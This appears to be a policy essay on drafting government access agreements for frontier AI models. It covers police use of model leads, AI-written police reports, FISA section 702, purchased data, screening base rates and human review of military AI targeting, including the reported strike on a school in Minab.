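Suppose a detective investigating a warehouse fire gives a model 40,000 messages from a phone that she seized and searched under a warrant. The model names a former employee as the likely arsonist and cites a message in which he threatened to burn down the warehouse. In the United States, she needs reasonable suspicion to stop him briefly, and probable cause to arrest him or to get a warrant for his house. To meet either standard, she must be able to give a judge facts that point to him. The message counts as such a fact once she has read it and checked who sent it and when, but a score of 87% from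 the model counts only if someone can show how often such scores have been right in similar cases.

The agreement should treat the model's answer as a lead. An officer should confirm it from the original evidence before any stop, search or arrest. If she applies for a warrant, she should tell the judge that a model produced the lead and what tests have shown about the model's reliability.

The confirmation also has to be independent. In a Detroit theft case, facial recognition software matched a blurred image from a shop's camera to Robert Williams's old driving licence photo. A security contractor then picked his photo out of a line-up, but she had only watched the same video, so her choice added almost no evidence. Police arrested Williams in January 2020 for stealing watches and held him for about 30 hours, though he was innocent. Under a 2024 settlement, Detroit police may not arrest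 anyone on a facial recognition match alone, or on a line-up that follows directly from one.

### What the defence needs to see

American prosecutors must give the defence any important evidence that favours the accused, a rule the Supreme Court set in *Brady v. Maryland* (1963). A frontier model can answer the same question differently each time. If a detective asks a model five times who started a fire and keeps only the best answer, the defence may be entitled to the other four, especially if one of them names someone other than the accused.

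Courts have begun to apply this duty to software. *Supreme Court Geofence Ruling Expands Constitutional Privacy Protection for Electronic Records*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss, cites *State v. Arteaga*, a 2023 New Jersey appeal in which the court ordered disclosure of details about a facial recognition search. In England and Wales, prosecutors must disclose material that might reasonably undermine their case or help the accused, which could include a model's contrary answers.

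An AI model's output is harder for a defendant to challenge at trial than a laboratory report. The Supreme Court held in 2009 that prosecutors generally can't use a laboratory report against a defendant unless the defendant can question the analyst behind it. With a model there is no analyst to question, and several federal appeals courts have held that a machine's raw output isn't a witness's statement. In August 2025 the federal judiciary published a draft rule, Rule 707, that would fill part of this gap by holding machine output to the reliability standard for expert witnesses when no expert presents it.

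English experience shows the danger of trusting computer evidence by default. Courts there have long presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it wasn't. Prosecutors used data from Horizon, the Post Office's faulty accounting system, to convict hundreds of sub-postmasters, most of whom had no means of finding the faults.

A defence expert may want to test the model herself, but the vendor may have retired it by the time of the trial. The agreement can deal with this:

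> When the agency uses the model in a criminal investigation, it shall keep every request, answer and setting until the case and all appeals end, and give them to the prosecutor. The vendor shall keep a copy of the model version the agency used for court-supervised testing, and shall not rely on trade secrecy to prevent that testing.

Some vendors will refuse to keep old models running for years. They could store the weights offline and load them only when a judge orders a test.

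Police shouldn't rely on the courts to catch their mistakes later. American judges often admit evidence from a search that violated the Fourth Amendment if officers relied on a warrant in good faith. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) predicts that Okello Chatrie, a convicted robber whose appeal produced the year's main privacy ruling, will lose because of this exception.

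### Police reports written by AI

Axon, which makes body cameras, sells a product called Draft One that turns a camera's audio into a draft police report. The officer corrects the draft, fills in the gaps and signs it. Prosecutors may rely on that report to decide whether to charge someone. Most American defendants who are convicted plead guilty, so in most cases nobody questions the officer about the report in court.

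When police in Heber City, Utah, tested report-writing software, one draft said an officer had turned into a frog, because *The Princess and the Frog* was playing in the background. That error is easy to spot, but a draft that attributes a threat to the wrong brother is much more dangerous because it reads like an ordinary report.

AI report-writing tools are sold to police mainly as a way to save time. In *No Man's Hand* (2024), the criminologist Ian Adams and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial with 85 patrol officers at a medium-sized American police department. They compared 755 reports and found that AI assistance made no significant difference to how long officers took to write them. The trial didn't measure accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the AI drafts were better or worse than officers' own. An agency that buys such a tool to save time should run a similar trial before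 renewing the contract.

California has regulated these reports since 1 January 2026. Each police agency in the state must have a policy under which:

- the report names the AI program and discloses on each page that AI wrote all or part of it;
- the officer signs to confirm that she has reviewed the contents and that the facts are true;
- the agency keeps the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the final report;
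- the agency keeps a record of who used the program and which recordings it drew on.

The rule about drafts may matter most to a defendant. If the first draft quotes him as saying "I never hit him" and the final report quotes him as saying "I hit him", his lawyer can ask who made the change. The Electronic Frontier Foundation reported in July 2025 that Draft One did not keep the original draft, so lawyers could not then compare the two versions.

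The California law doesn't require police to test the software's accuracy. It also lets an officer read the draft before recording her own memory of the event, and a fluent draft can easily replace a hazy memory. An access agreement could require her to dictate a short account first and store it with the draft.

### European rules on police use

The EU AI Act's exemption for national security does not cover ordinary policing. Since February 2025, the Act has banned police from using AI to predict that someone will commit a crime based solely on a profile of them or their personality traits. It still allows AI to support a human assessment that already rests on objective facts linked to a crime. A detective could use a model to help assess the former employee's threat, but not to identify him as a future arsonist because he was young, poor and had changed jobs often.

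The Act also bans law enforcement from using live facial recognition in public places, except to find particular victims or missing people, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find a suspect in certain serious crimes. A country must first pass its own law to allow these uses, and a judge or an independent authority must approve each one. In an emergency, police may start without approval but must request it within 24 hours. If the request is rejected, they must stop and delete the results.

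Other police uses count as high-risk, including software that evaluates the reliability of evidence, estimates someone's risk of reoffending, or profiles people during an investigation. The duties for these uses include human oversight, logs and accuracy tests. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027.

A police officer's use of a general-purpose model can move in and out of the high-risk category within one conversation. Tidying the grammar of a witness statement is probably not high-risk, but if the officer then asks whether the witness is lying, the model is being used to evaluate evidence. A European police agreement should therefore either require such questions to be blocked or apply the high-risk duties to the whole system. An agreement signed now will probably still be running in December 2027, so it makes sense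 to include the duties from the start.

A 2016 EU directive on personal data already forbids police from relying solely on automated processing for decisions that seriously harm someone, unless a law authorises this and gives the person at least the right to human intervention.

### The law behind intelligence work

OpenAI's Pentagon contract lists several authorities that intelligence work must follow. They limit different things and include the Fourth Amendment, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), Executive Order 12333 and directives that require "a defined foreign intelligence purpose".

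The Fourth Amendment protects Americans, and most other people inside the United States, against unreasonable searches. It generally doesn't protect foreigners abroad. Police generally need a warrant to search for evidence of a crime, but intelligence agencies have more latitude. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that the amendment doesn't require a warrant for a search reasonably designed to acquire foreign intelligence.

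Congress passed FISA in 1978 to control spying inside the United States. An agency that wants to tap communications there must usually persuade a special court that the target is probably a foreign power or its agent. Section 702, added in 2008, removed the need for individual orders when the target was a foreigner abroad. The court instead approved general procedures for up to a year, and American phone and internet companies had to hand over the target's messages.

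Agencies had an estimated 349,823 foreign targets under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). When a target writes to someone in the United States, the agencies collect that message too, and the FBI can search the collected messages for an American's name without a warrant. By the FBI's count, it ran 119,383 searches for Americans' data in 2022, 5,518 in 2024 and 7,413 in 2025. These totals may be too low because the FBI had failed to track all its searches, as Goitein (2026), of the Brennan Center for Justice, pointed out in testimony to Congress in January.

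Section 702 had an end date from the start, and it expired on 12 June 2026 because Congress didn't renew it again. Orders already in force continue until they run out, and the court reportedly gave a one-year approval in March, so collection can go on until 17 March 2027. After that, the government will generally need an individual order for each target, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). In mid-November, members of Congress were still arguing over whether to revive the power through the annual defence bill. Sledge (2026) reports in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that the leading Democrats on the intelligence committees want to renew it before the new Congress arrives, while Senator Ron Wyden and others are holding out for major reforms such as a warrant requirement.

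An access agreement that cites section 702 as a legal basis should therefore give 17 March 2027 as an end date. Agencies may look for another basis. In June two Republican committee chairmen asked the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap. The expiry also removed a protection for Americans, because the same part of FISA required agencies to get a court order before targeting an American abroad.

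Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981, governs most spying that FISA doesn't cover, especially abroad. No court approves this work in advance. Agencies follow procedures that the attorney general has approved for collecting, keeping and sharing information about Americans. A president can rewrite the order without Congress.

The order defines foreign intelligence as information about the capabilities, intentions or activities of foreign governments, organisations and people, or of international terrorists. This definition excludes an analyst's search for his former wife in Ohio, but it could cover almost anything a foreigner does. The agreement should require analysts to record the question they are trying to answer, such as which companies supply parts for a particular missile, and not just the name of a country.

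Military analysts may also do work for the police. OpenAI's contract rules out domestic law enforcement "except as permitted by the Posse Comitatus Act and other applicable law". That Act generally stops soldiers from enforcing civilian law, but another statute lets the military share information about crimes that it comes across in its normal work. A Pentagon analyst could therefore probably send the police a model's findings without breaching the contract. A drafter who wants to prevent or limit this should ban such transfers, or require a record and a lawyer's approval for each one.

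### Bought and public data

Suppose a military intelligence office pays a broker for a year of location data on phones in Denver. The broker has replaced names with advertising identifiers, the codes that apps use to recognise a phone. The office adds property records, voter rolls and public social media posts. An analyst then asks a model who attended a protest in June, where they sleep and which of them have visited an addiction clinic, and an hour later he has a file on each of them.

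The office may never have needed a judge's approval. American surveillance law mostly regulates how the government obtains information, and a purchase doesn't compel anyone to disclose it. The Pentagon's 2016 manual on intelligence activities defines "publicly available" information to include information the public can buy, so a broker's file can fall into the same category as a newspaper. The agency must still have an authorised purpose and follow rules on keeping and sharing data about Americans, but those rules leave a lot of room for analysis.

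Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center warns in *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* (2026) that commercial language models give the Pentagon a powerful surveillance tool that it could turn on Americans. In *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* (2026), she argues that the models also erode the rules that protect Americans in foreign intelligence work. This could happen with the FBI's search rules, which apply mainly when someone searches for a particular American, for example by name or phone number. If an analyst asks a model to summarise everything a foreign target's contacts wrote about a strike, the answer may describe a dozen Americans even though the analyst didn't search for any of them.

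The Supreme Court has come closest to this problem in two cases about phone location. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), it held that police conduct a search when they get seven days of a suspect's location records from his phone company. *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) extended this to shorter periods and to data that apps collect. After a 2019 bank robbery in Virginia, police got a warrant for Google's records of every phone within 150 metres of the bank during one hour. Google produced anonymous data on 19 users. Officers narrowed the list to nine and then to three, and Google named those three, including Chatrie. The Court held by six votes to three on 29 June 2026 that this was a search, even though the police obtained only two hours of his movements. It left a lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid.

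Part of the Court's reasoning also applies to analysing records. Before digital tracking, following someone for weeks was so costly that police rarely did it, and the justices refused to let new technology remove the privacy that this expense had protected. A model removes a similar obstacle, the labour of reading. But both rulings concern police acquiring records from a company, and, as Criminal Legal News' *Surveillance for Sale* points out, neither decided whether a purchase counts as a search.

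Laperruque and Ringrose (2026), in *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, argue that if people don't give up their privacy by using an app, it makes little sense that the government can take it away by paying the app's data broker. They expect agencies to keep resisting this view. Immigration and Customs Enforcement, for example, has claimed that buying data tied to advertising identifiers raises no Fourth Amendment problem, although analysts can often work out whose phone an identifier belongs to. Secrecy also makes purchases hard to challenge, because few people learn that an agency bought their data.

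A separate dispute is whether officials need a warrant to search data the government already holds. CSIS's *Section 702* argues that they need none to read what they lawfully have, just as the FBI needs none to get a suspect's tax returns from the tax agency. The secret surveillance court has held four times that an FBI search of section 702 data is not a separate event under the Fourth Amendment. A federal judge in Brooklyn disagreed in a decision released in January 2025. The Supreme Court's phone cases also weaken the argument, since police who lawfully take a phone during an arrest still need a warrant to search it.

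Some European law treats analyzing data as a separate intrusion from collecting it. In 2023 Germany's Constitutional Court ruled against two state laws that let police run automated analysis across their databases, because the laws set too low a threshold for it. The police had collected the data lawfully, but the court held that combining it could reveal new things about people and so needed its own justification. British intelligence agencies generally need a warrant to keep and examine a large set of personal data, even if they bought it. In 2024, however, Parliament created a lighter procedure for data in which people have little expectation of privacy.

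Anthropic tried to close the American gap by asking the Pentagon to promise in its contract not to collect Americans' public information in bulk, including location, browsing and financial data from brokers. The Pentagon refused, according to Axios' *OpenAI-Pentagon deal faces same safety concerns that plagued Anthropic talks*. OpenAI's first contract language covered only private information. A company spokesperson defended it by arguing that the military may use public information only for authorised national security missions, but within days OpenAI and the Pentagon agreed on the March amendment, which explicitly mentions purchased data.

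The amendment covers "personal or identifiable information", a phrase that seems to include advertising identifiers and so to reject the immigration agency's argument. But its sentence on bought data mentions only data acquired commercially. Property records and public posts, which the Denver office could get for nothing, come under only the general ban on intentional surveillance, with the weaknesses described earlier. A clause that regulated the analysis would cover both:

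> The agency shall not use the model to search, combine or rank records about people in the United States in bulk, whatever the source of the records, unless an official outside the unit has approved the specific question in writing. Before using the results to identify a person, the agency shall get any court order it would have needed to compel the same records.

The second sentence means that an agency can no longer avoid getting a judge's approval by buying the data. A department could still use the same data to study traffic jams, because that doesn't require identifying anyone. The parties would have to add an exception for emergencies such as a kidnapping, with a court's review afterwards.

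### What a 99% accurate tool finds

Wider analysis can also flag far more innocent people than plotters. Suppose an agency screens a million people, 100 of whom are planning attacks, with a tool that is right 99% of the time about both the plotters and everyone else. It would correctly flag about 99 plotters and wrongly flag about 10,000 other people.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
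| Plotters | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Everyone else | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,098 | 989,902 | 1,000,000 |

The tool flags 10,098 people, of whom only 99, about 1%, are plotters and 9,999 are innocent. It is rarely wrong about any one person, but it examines 9,999 innocent people for every plotter, so it flags far more innocent people than plotters.

A flag still raises the chance that someone is a plotter from one in 10,000 to about one in 100. That could justify a quick look at records the agency already lawfully holds, but not a search of someone's house, since officers who searched the homes of all 10,098 people flagged would be wrong about 99 times out of 100.

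Even at half an hour each, reviewing the flags would take one full-time analyst about 5,000 hours, or nearly three years. She would clear about 100 innocent people for every plotter, and might start clearing everyone by habit. If her manager told her only that the tool was "99% accurate", she might instead assume that nearly everyone on her list was guilty.

A second test helps if it is independent of the first. A different tool with the same accuracy would flag 98 of the 99 plotters and about 100 of the 9,999 others, so roughly half of the people flagged by both tools would be plotters. But if both tools use the same location file, and a man has lent his phone to his cousin, both will probably make the same mistake. Asking the same model to check its own answer helps even less.

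Screening usually works better on a smaller group that investigators already have reason to suspect. If they screen 1,000 people who have been in contact with known plotters, and 50 of those people are plotters themselves, the same tool would flag about 50 plotters and ten others, so more than 80% of its flags would be right. Most of the improvement comes from the evidence used to select the 1,000, which is a practical reason for the law to require suspicion before a search.

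Real screening is likely to be less accurate than the example. Nobody knows how many plotters there are, and agencies have few past cases on which to test a tool. Plotters also change their behaviour when they learn what it looks for. An access agreement that allows screening at all should set rules for what happens to a flag:

- Nobody may stop, search, arrest or watchlist a person because of a flag alone.
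- Anyone who passes on a flag must include the share of similar flags that turned out to be right.
- A flag expires after 30 days unless an analyst finds separate evidence.
- The agency removes expired flags from the data that its models search, so that an old mistake can't count as evidence in the next screening.

The tool also missed one plotter, so officers shouldn't treat the lack of a flag as a reason to drop a case that rests on other evidence.

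### How much analysis to allow

The agencies first point to the value of what they already collect. McDaniel (2026), in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*, reports the government's estimate that over 60% of the president's daily briefing draws on information collected under section 702. The Senate Republican Leader's *Senate Democrats Must Not Let FISA Section 702 Lapse* quotes General Dan Caine, the country's top military officer, warning that losing it would "increase risk to the Joint Force". But collected messages help only if they are read in time. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, American agencies held information about two of the hijackers but failed to put it together. A model might find such links in minutes.

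Officials can also argue that a model protects privacy. If it picks 20 relevant messages out of two million, analysts read fewer messages from innocent people than they would with a crude keyword search. Officials can also point out that advertisers and foreign spies can get the same data the government buys. FBI Director Kash Patel told senators that the bureau's purchases were lawful and had "led to some valuable intelligence", according to My Privacy Blog.

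Civil liberties groups reply that the government, unlike advertisers, can arrest people. They also point to past misuse. A court opinion released in 2023 revealed that the FBI had searched section 702 data for the names of more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. Senator Wyden (2026) told colleagues in June that a still-secret opinion from March describes further "serious abuses". The administration had declined a request from the intelligence committee's leaders to publish it by 15 May. With a frontier model, an official could not only look up the donors but also get a summary of each one's friends, debts and opinions.

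In November, 27 groups opposed adding section 702 to the defence bill, according to Demand Progress' *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026). They want agencies to get a warrant before searching for Americans' messages, and to stop buying data to avoid needing one. Developments Today's *The Loophole at the Heart of American Surveillance* describes a bipartisan bill that would require police to get a warrant before buying data. Sherman (2026), in *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement’s Data-Buying Transparency?*, wants Congress to make federal police disclose what data they buy and how they use it. Disclosure alone wouldn't stop the Denver office, but it would let people know about a practice they could challenge.

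Tighter rules on searches for Americans may not make section 702 much less useful. The FBI's recorded searches for Americans fell by 94% between 2022 and 2025, yet officials still describe section 702 as indispensable. Much of its value therefore probably comes from foreign targets, though the untracked searches make this less certain. An access agreement can make the same distinction by letting analysts use a model freely on the messages of approved foreign targets, but requiring a court order, except in emergencies, before they use it to look for an American. That rule would not protect foreigners, who would still depend on the agreement's limits on purpose and on flags.

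## Military planning and targeting

If a model wrongly flags an innocent man, an intelligence agency that acts on the flag may watch him for months, whereas a military headquarters may kill him and everyone else in the building. But armed forces also use models for a great deal of non-lethal work, so an access agreement has to separate lethal from non-lethal uses.

### From fuel supplies to weapon control

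| Task | Example of what a model produces | Bearing on lethal force |
|---|---|---|
| Logistics | A schedule for moving fuel to three airbases | Remote |
| War-gaming | A forecast of how an enemy would respond to a blockade | Remote |
| Course-of-action analysis | A comparison of two plans for taking a port | Indirect, though one plan may need far more bombing |
| Target development | A file describing a building as a missile workshop | Direct, because the file gives the reason for an attack |
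| Target proposal | A ranked list of buildings to strike tonight | Direct |
| Weaponeering | A choice of bomb and time of day, with an estimate of civilian deaths | Direct |
| Weapon control | Commands that steer a drone into a truck | The output itself applies the force |

A model's output first bears directly on lethal force during target development, when it describes a particular person or place as something to attack. An error in a target file may go unnoticed until the strike, whereas an error in a fuel schedule is noticed when aircraft can't fly. Course-of-action analysis is harder to classify, because a model that recommends a plan that starts with destroying a power station has in effect proposed a target, even if the officer asked only for a comparison of plans.

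Military staff could describe every task in the table except the last as "planning". A vendor that licensed its model for "military planning" with fuel schedules in mind would have little ground for complaint if a targeting cell used it to choose bombs. Anthropic's ban on fully autonomous weapons wouldn't help either, as long as an officer approved each target. The purpose clause should therefore state where the model's role ends:

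> The agency may use the model to plan the supply, movement and training of its own forces, and to compare courses of action. Except for the tasks in Annex D, it shall not use the model to name, describe or rank any person, place or object for attack, or to choose a weapon.

Annex D would list any targeting tasks that both sides accept, with the review that each one needs.

### The law of armed conflict

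The main written rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. Britain and most other NATO members have ratified it. The United States has not, but it accepts the basic principles below as binding.

Under the principle of distinction, attackers may aim only at fighters and military objectives. An object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage at the time. A barracks that has become a school is a civilian object. Under the Protocol, attackers who doubt whether a school is in military use must presume that it isn't.

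The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be "excessive" compared with the direct military advantage. A model can estimate that a strike would kill six civilians, but it can't determine whether that number is excessive, because the law gives no formula for weighing civilian lives against military advantage. A commander has to make that judgment and be accountable for it.

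The duty to take precautions applies to everyone who plans or decides on an attack. They must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that reduce harm to civilians, and call off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian. The duty therefore applies to work on a target file, even if the software that wrote the file isn't a weapon. The pace of the operation is a poor excuse for not opening a recent image of the building that was available.

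Article 36 of the Protocol also requires states to check whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be illegal. The Pentagon reviews new weapons under its own policy. Lawyers can examine a missile because it has a known warhead and a stated use, but a general-purpose model has no single use to examine. Lawyers disagree about whether software that only proposes targets needs a review. An access agreement can avoid this dispute by requiring a legal review of every task in the annex, and a new review when the vendor replaces the model.

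### What Directive 3000.09 requires

American weapons with autonomous functions must comply with Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Its central rule is that the weapons must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...", but it doesn't specify which levels are appropriate.

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not require a person to approve each target. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before troops receive it. When the Pentagon issued the current version of the directive, Breaking Defense quoted an assessment that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

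The directive does not require a human operator to be in the loop. A Pentagon official told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities", but that may only describe how the military has behaved.

Many weapons are exempt from the senior review, including semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected, and ship's guns that shoot down incoming missiles while a sailor supervises. As of March 2019, no weapon had needed the review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). The deputy defense secretary can also waive the senior review, but not the legal review, when the military need is urgent. The 2026 defence act requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of each waiver within 30 days and give its reasons, according to a summary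 by the Emerging Technology Observatory.

The directive's biggest gap for frontier models is its scope. It excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms and anything that isn't a weapon system, so it probably doesn't cover software that proposes targets to an officer, even if the officer acts on the proposal within a minute.

The U.S. Congress could change this with a wider definition, but Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, finds no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means. One bill covers weapons that can "select and engage" targets without further intervention, while another covers those that can "identify, select, or engage" them. Because of the word "or", the second bill could cover a system that only identified targets, though someone would still have to decide whether the software was part of a weapon system.

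Where the directive does apply, it may conflict with the Pentagon's timetable for new models. An approved autonomous weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms change beyond what the earlier approval covers. If a drone relied on a frontier model, replacing the model could trigger that review, and its six signatures would be hard to collect within the 30 days Hegseth allows for making new models available.

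Allied standards are no more exact. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, British policy calls for "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's principles call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care". An officer couldn't tell from any of these phrases how long to spend on a target or what evidence to look at.

In NSPM-11, Trump ordered an update of the directive by 3 September 2026. As the deadline arrived, *Trump's AI mandate*, a commentary in the Washington Examiner, argued that better definitions alone would not secure human control. No revised directive appears to have been made public by early December, though the Pentagon may have finished one without publishing it, so outsiders can't tell what has changed, if anything. The White House text calls for AI that will "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". That wording is compatible both with a person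 approving every strike and with a commander activating a weapon that selects its own targets.

### Maven and the school in Minab

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that Palantir's Maven system helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike hit a school in Minab. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) puts the death toll at 175, mostly young girls, while Newsweek reports that about 120 children were killed.

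The strike and the deaths of many children are established, but most of what the public knows about AI's part comes from press reports. Claude was reportedly running inside Maven at the time. Newsweek cites reports in which US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer relay technology scholar Kevin Baker's argument that old information led Maven to the school. The site had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, but no longer was by 2016. Baker blames the people who didn't update a database and those who built "a system fast enough to make that failure lethal".

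O'Shaughnessy and Oyer describe Claude's involvement in the school strike as speculation. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know whether Claude had played a part and said that a human makes the final decision. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). The Pentagon had still not released its findings by 26 November.

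Nobody has publicly shown that a language model selected the school as a target or processed its file. Maven could have displayed an old database entry without using Claude. If Baker is right, a more accurate model might not have saved the children, because it would have accurately repeated what the database held. A vendor's tests of the model alone wouldn't have revealed the problem.

### Testing the "human in the loop"

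An officer may well have approved the Minab strike, in which case there was a human in the loop. Whether that officer had a real chance to stop it depends on how much time they had, what evidence they could see, whether they could refuse, and whether they had to give reasons.

At 1,000 targets in 24 hours, the military strikes one every 86 seconds on average. The table uses invented numbers of reviewers to illustrate what this pace could mean for them if they share the targets equally and do all their checking during those 24 hours.

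| Reviewers on duty at any time | Time per target if one person checks it | Time per reviewer if two people check it separately |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 minutes | Not possible |
| 10 | 14.4 minutes | 7.2 minutes |
| 50 | 72 minutes | 36 minutes |

The actual reviewers may have had far longer, since militaries prepare many fixed targets months or years before a war. But a file prepared that early can go out of date. A building approved one year may have classrooms in it the next, so someone has to check it again shortly before the attack.

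A headquarters could carefully check 1,000 targets a day with 42 reviewers. Spending half an hour on each target would take 500 hours, which requires 21 people on duty around the clock, or 42 people working 12-hour shifts. Trained image analysts and military lawyers are scarce, but a force that can carry out 1,000 strikes in a day can probably find 42 of them.

Extra time is of little use without evidence. A reviewer who saw only a database entry reading "Revolutionary Guard compound" could study it for an hour and find nothing wrong, even though a recent photograph might immediately show her a playground. A summary written by a model can make errors harder to spot by leaving out the date of the information, or by presenting three reports that copied the same old entry as independent. The reviewer therefore needs to be able to open the original sources.

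The officer reviewing a target also needs to be able to reject it. If rejecting a target requires a written explanation and a call to a colonel, while approving it takes one click, tired officers will tend to approve. Commanders who measure success by the number of targets struck add to the pressure to approve. The reports of ignored warnings suggest that someone may have raised a doubt in time but had no power to stop the strike.

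A record of the operator's reasons lets investigators see whether she checked the building or relied only on the list. It also helps them treat her fairly. A Pentagon official told NOTUS that responsibility for lawful use rests with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". But it would be unfair to blame an operator who had 86 seconds and an old database entry, and the commander who set that pace should answer for it.

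The targeting annex could turn these tests into terms:

> The model may propose a target only if it gives the supporting evidence and the date of each item. Before approving an attack on a fixed target, an officer shall confirm the target's current use from a source that is less than 30 days old and that the model did not produce. She shall record her reasons. Any reviewer may halt an attack until an officer outside the targeting cell has resolved the reviewer's objection in writing.

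Thirty days is too long for a district where displaced families are moving into empty buildings, so commanders should be able to shorten the period but not extend it. The rule covers only fixed targets because a missile launcher that appeared five minutes ago cannot have month-old confirmation.

### The 2027 defence bill

In June 2026, both armed services committees in Congress wrote rules on military AI into their drafts of the annual defence bill. The House committee adopted its version 44 to 12, according to Breaking Defense's *HASC adopts FY27 defense policy bill, adds right to repair language* (2026). The Senate committee approved its version 18 to 9. The table draws on a draft from the House Armed Services Committee's cyber and technology subcommittee, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, and the Arms Control Association's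 *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

| | House committee | Senate committee |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Order the Pentagon to write or revise its own guidelines | Put requirements directly into law |
| Coverage | AI that recommends or materially influences decisions on force, including planning and target development | Autonomous weapons and military AI |
| Human role | The Pentagon would decide | "Appropriate levels of human judgment", with ways to supervise, stop and manually control a system |
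| Records | Reporting of AI incidents | Data and logic behind target selection; a store of failures and near misses |
| Adoption | A framework for deploying new models quickly | Encouragement to "maximize uses" of the technology |

The House language would have closed the gap in Directive 3000.09 by covering the software that proposes targets. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that this would be a "big change". He said planners in the Iran war had begun asking AI what to attack and with which weapons. He added that people on a human planning staff have different expertise and check one another, but it is almost impossible to understand how an AI system reached its decision.

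The Senate version was stronger on enforcement. Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, added a provision that would write the 2023 directive into law. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer report that the provision would effectively override Trump's order to revise the directive. Kelly still voted against the whole bill because of its cost and the president's decision to go to war without Congress. The committee also banned the use of AI in any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It did not adopt Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to ban the use of AI in choosing nuclear targets.

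Neither version became law in that form. The full House passed its bill on 22 July. On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text based on the House bill and its own June draft. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that the House had released a version the same day. Both chambers still had to pass the bill, and the president had to sign it.

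The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes autonomy requirements for uncrewed ships, standards for autonomous defences against small drones, and a trial of tools for protecting the data in AI systems. The Defense Post's *Final $1.14 Trillion US Defense Bill Leaves Out Iran War Limits* (2026) reports that the bill sets no limits on the Iran war. None of this shows whether the negotiators kept either committee's rules on human judgment and target selection. A drafter should confirm that those rules are in the enacted text before citing them as law.

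The Pentagon is also preparing to act without Congress on a related plan, a new Autonomous Warfare Command that Hegseth wants. The Senate Armed Services Committee's June bill would have permitted it. The command is due to start work by 1 October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). According to the memo, if no legislation arrives, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

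### Speed, supply and statutory limits

The military's case for speed is strongest in defence. If forty drones approached a ship at once, a sailor who had to approve each shot would run out of time, and the 2023 directive already allows for such cases. Some targets on land also vanish within minutes, because a crew can drive a missile launcher out of a tunnel, fire and hide it again. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* reports that American officials have said they may have to build lethal autonomous weapons if rivals do.

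Officers also need the model to stay available, because a headquarters that has replaced thirty planners with a model can't quickly bring them back. This is the reason for the no-disable requirement. Rules can also cause delays. Bill Bender, a retired Air Force general, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that AI in mission planning "begs for legislative oversight", but he worried that Congress would be slow to loosen restrictions as the technology improved.

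Supporters of a statute reply that a directive is too easy to rewrite. Zaza Tsotniashvili, a professor in Tbilisi, told O'Shaughnessy and Oyer that Congress was responding to a fear of civilian deaths "without any clear human decision-maker in the chain". This concern extends beyond the administration's opponents. Vice President JD Vance has spoken publicly about the need for safeguards on autonomous weapons, according to Rocco in *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*. The statement comes from an advocacy group that supports both Trump's memorandum and stronger AI rules in the defence bill.

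A statute could even make supply more reliable. If the same limits applied to every vendor and every military unit, officers would know before a war which tasks they may use a model for, and companies would have less reason to add their own restrictions.

But a law that repeated the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" would resolve little of officers' present uncertainty. It would also need people to enforce it. The Senate committee assigned the Pentagon's independent testing office to check these systems, but the Arms Control Association notes that the administration had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

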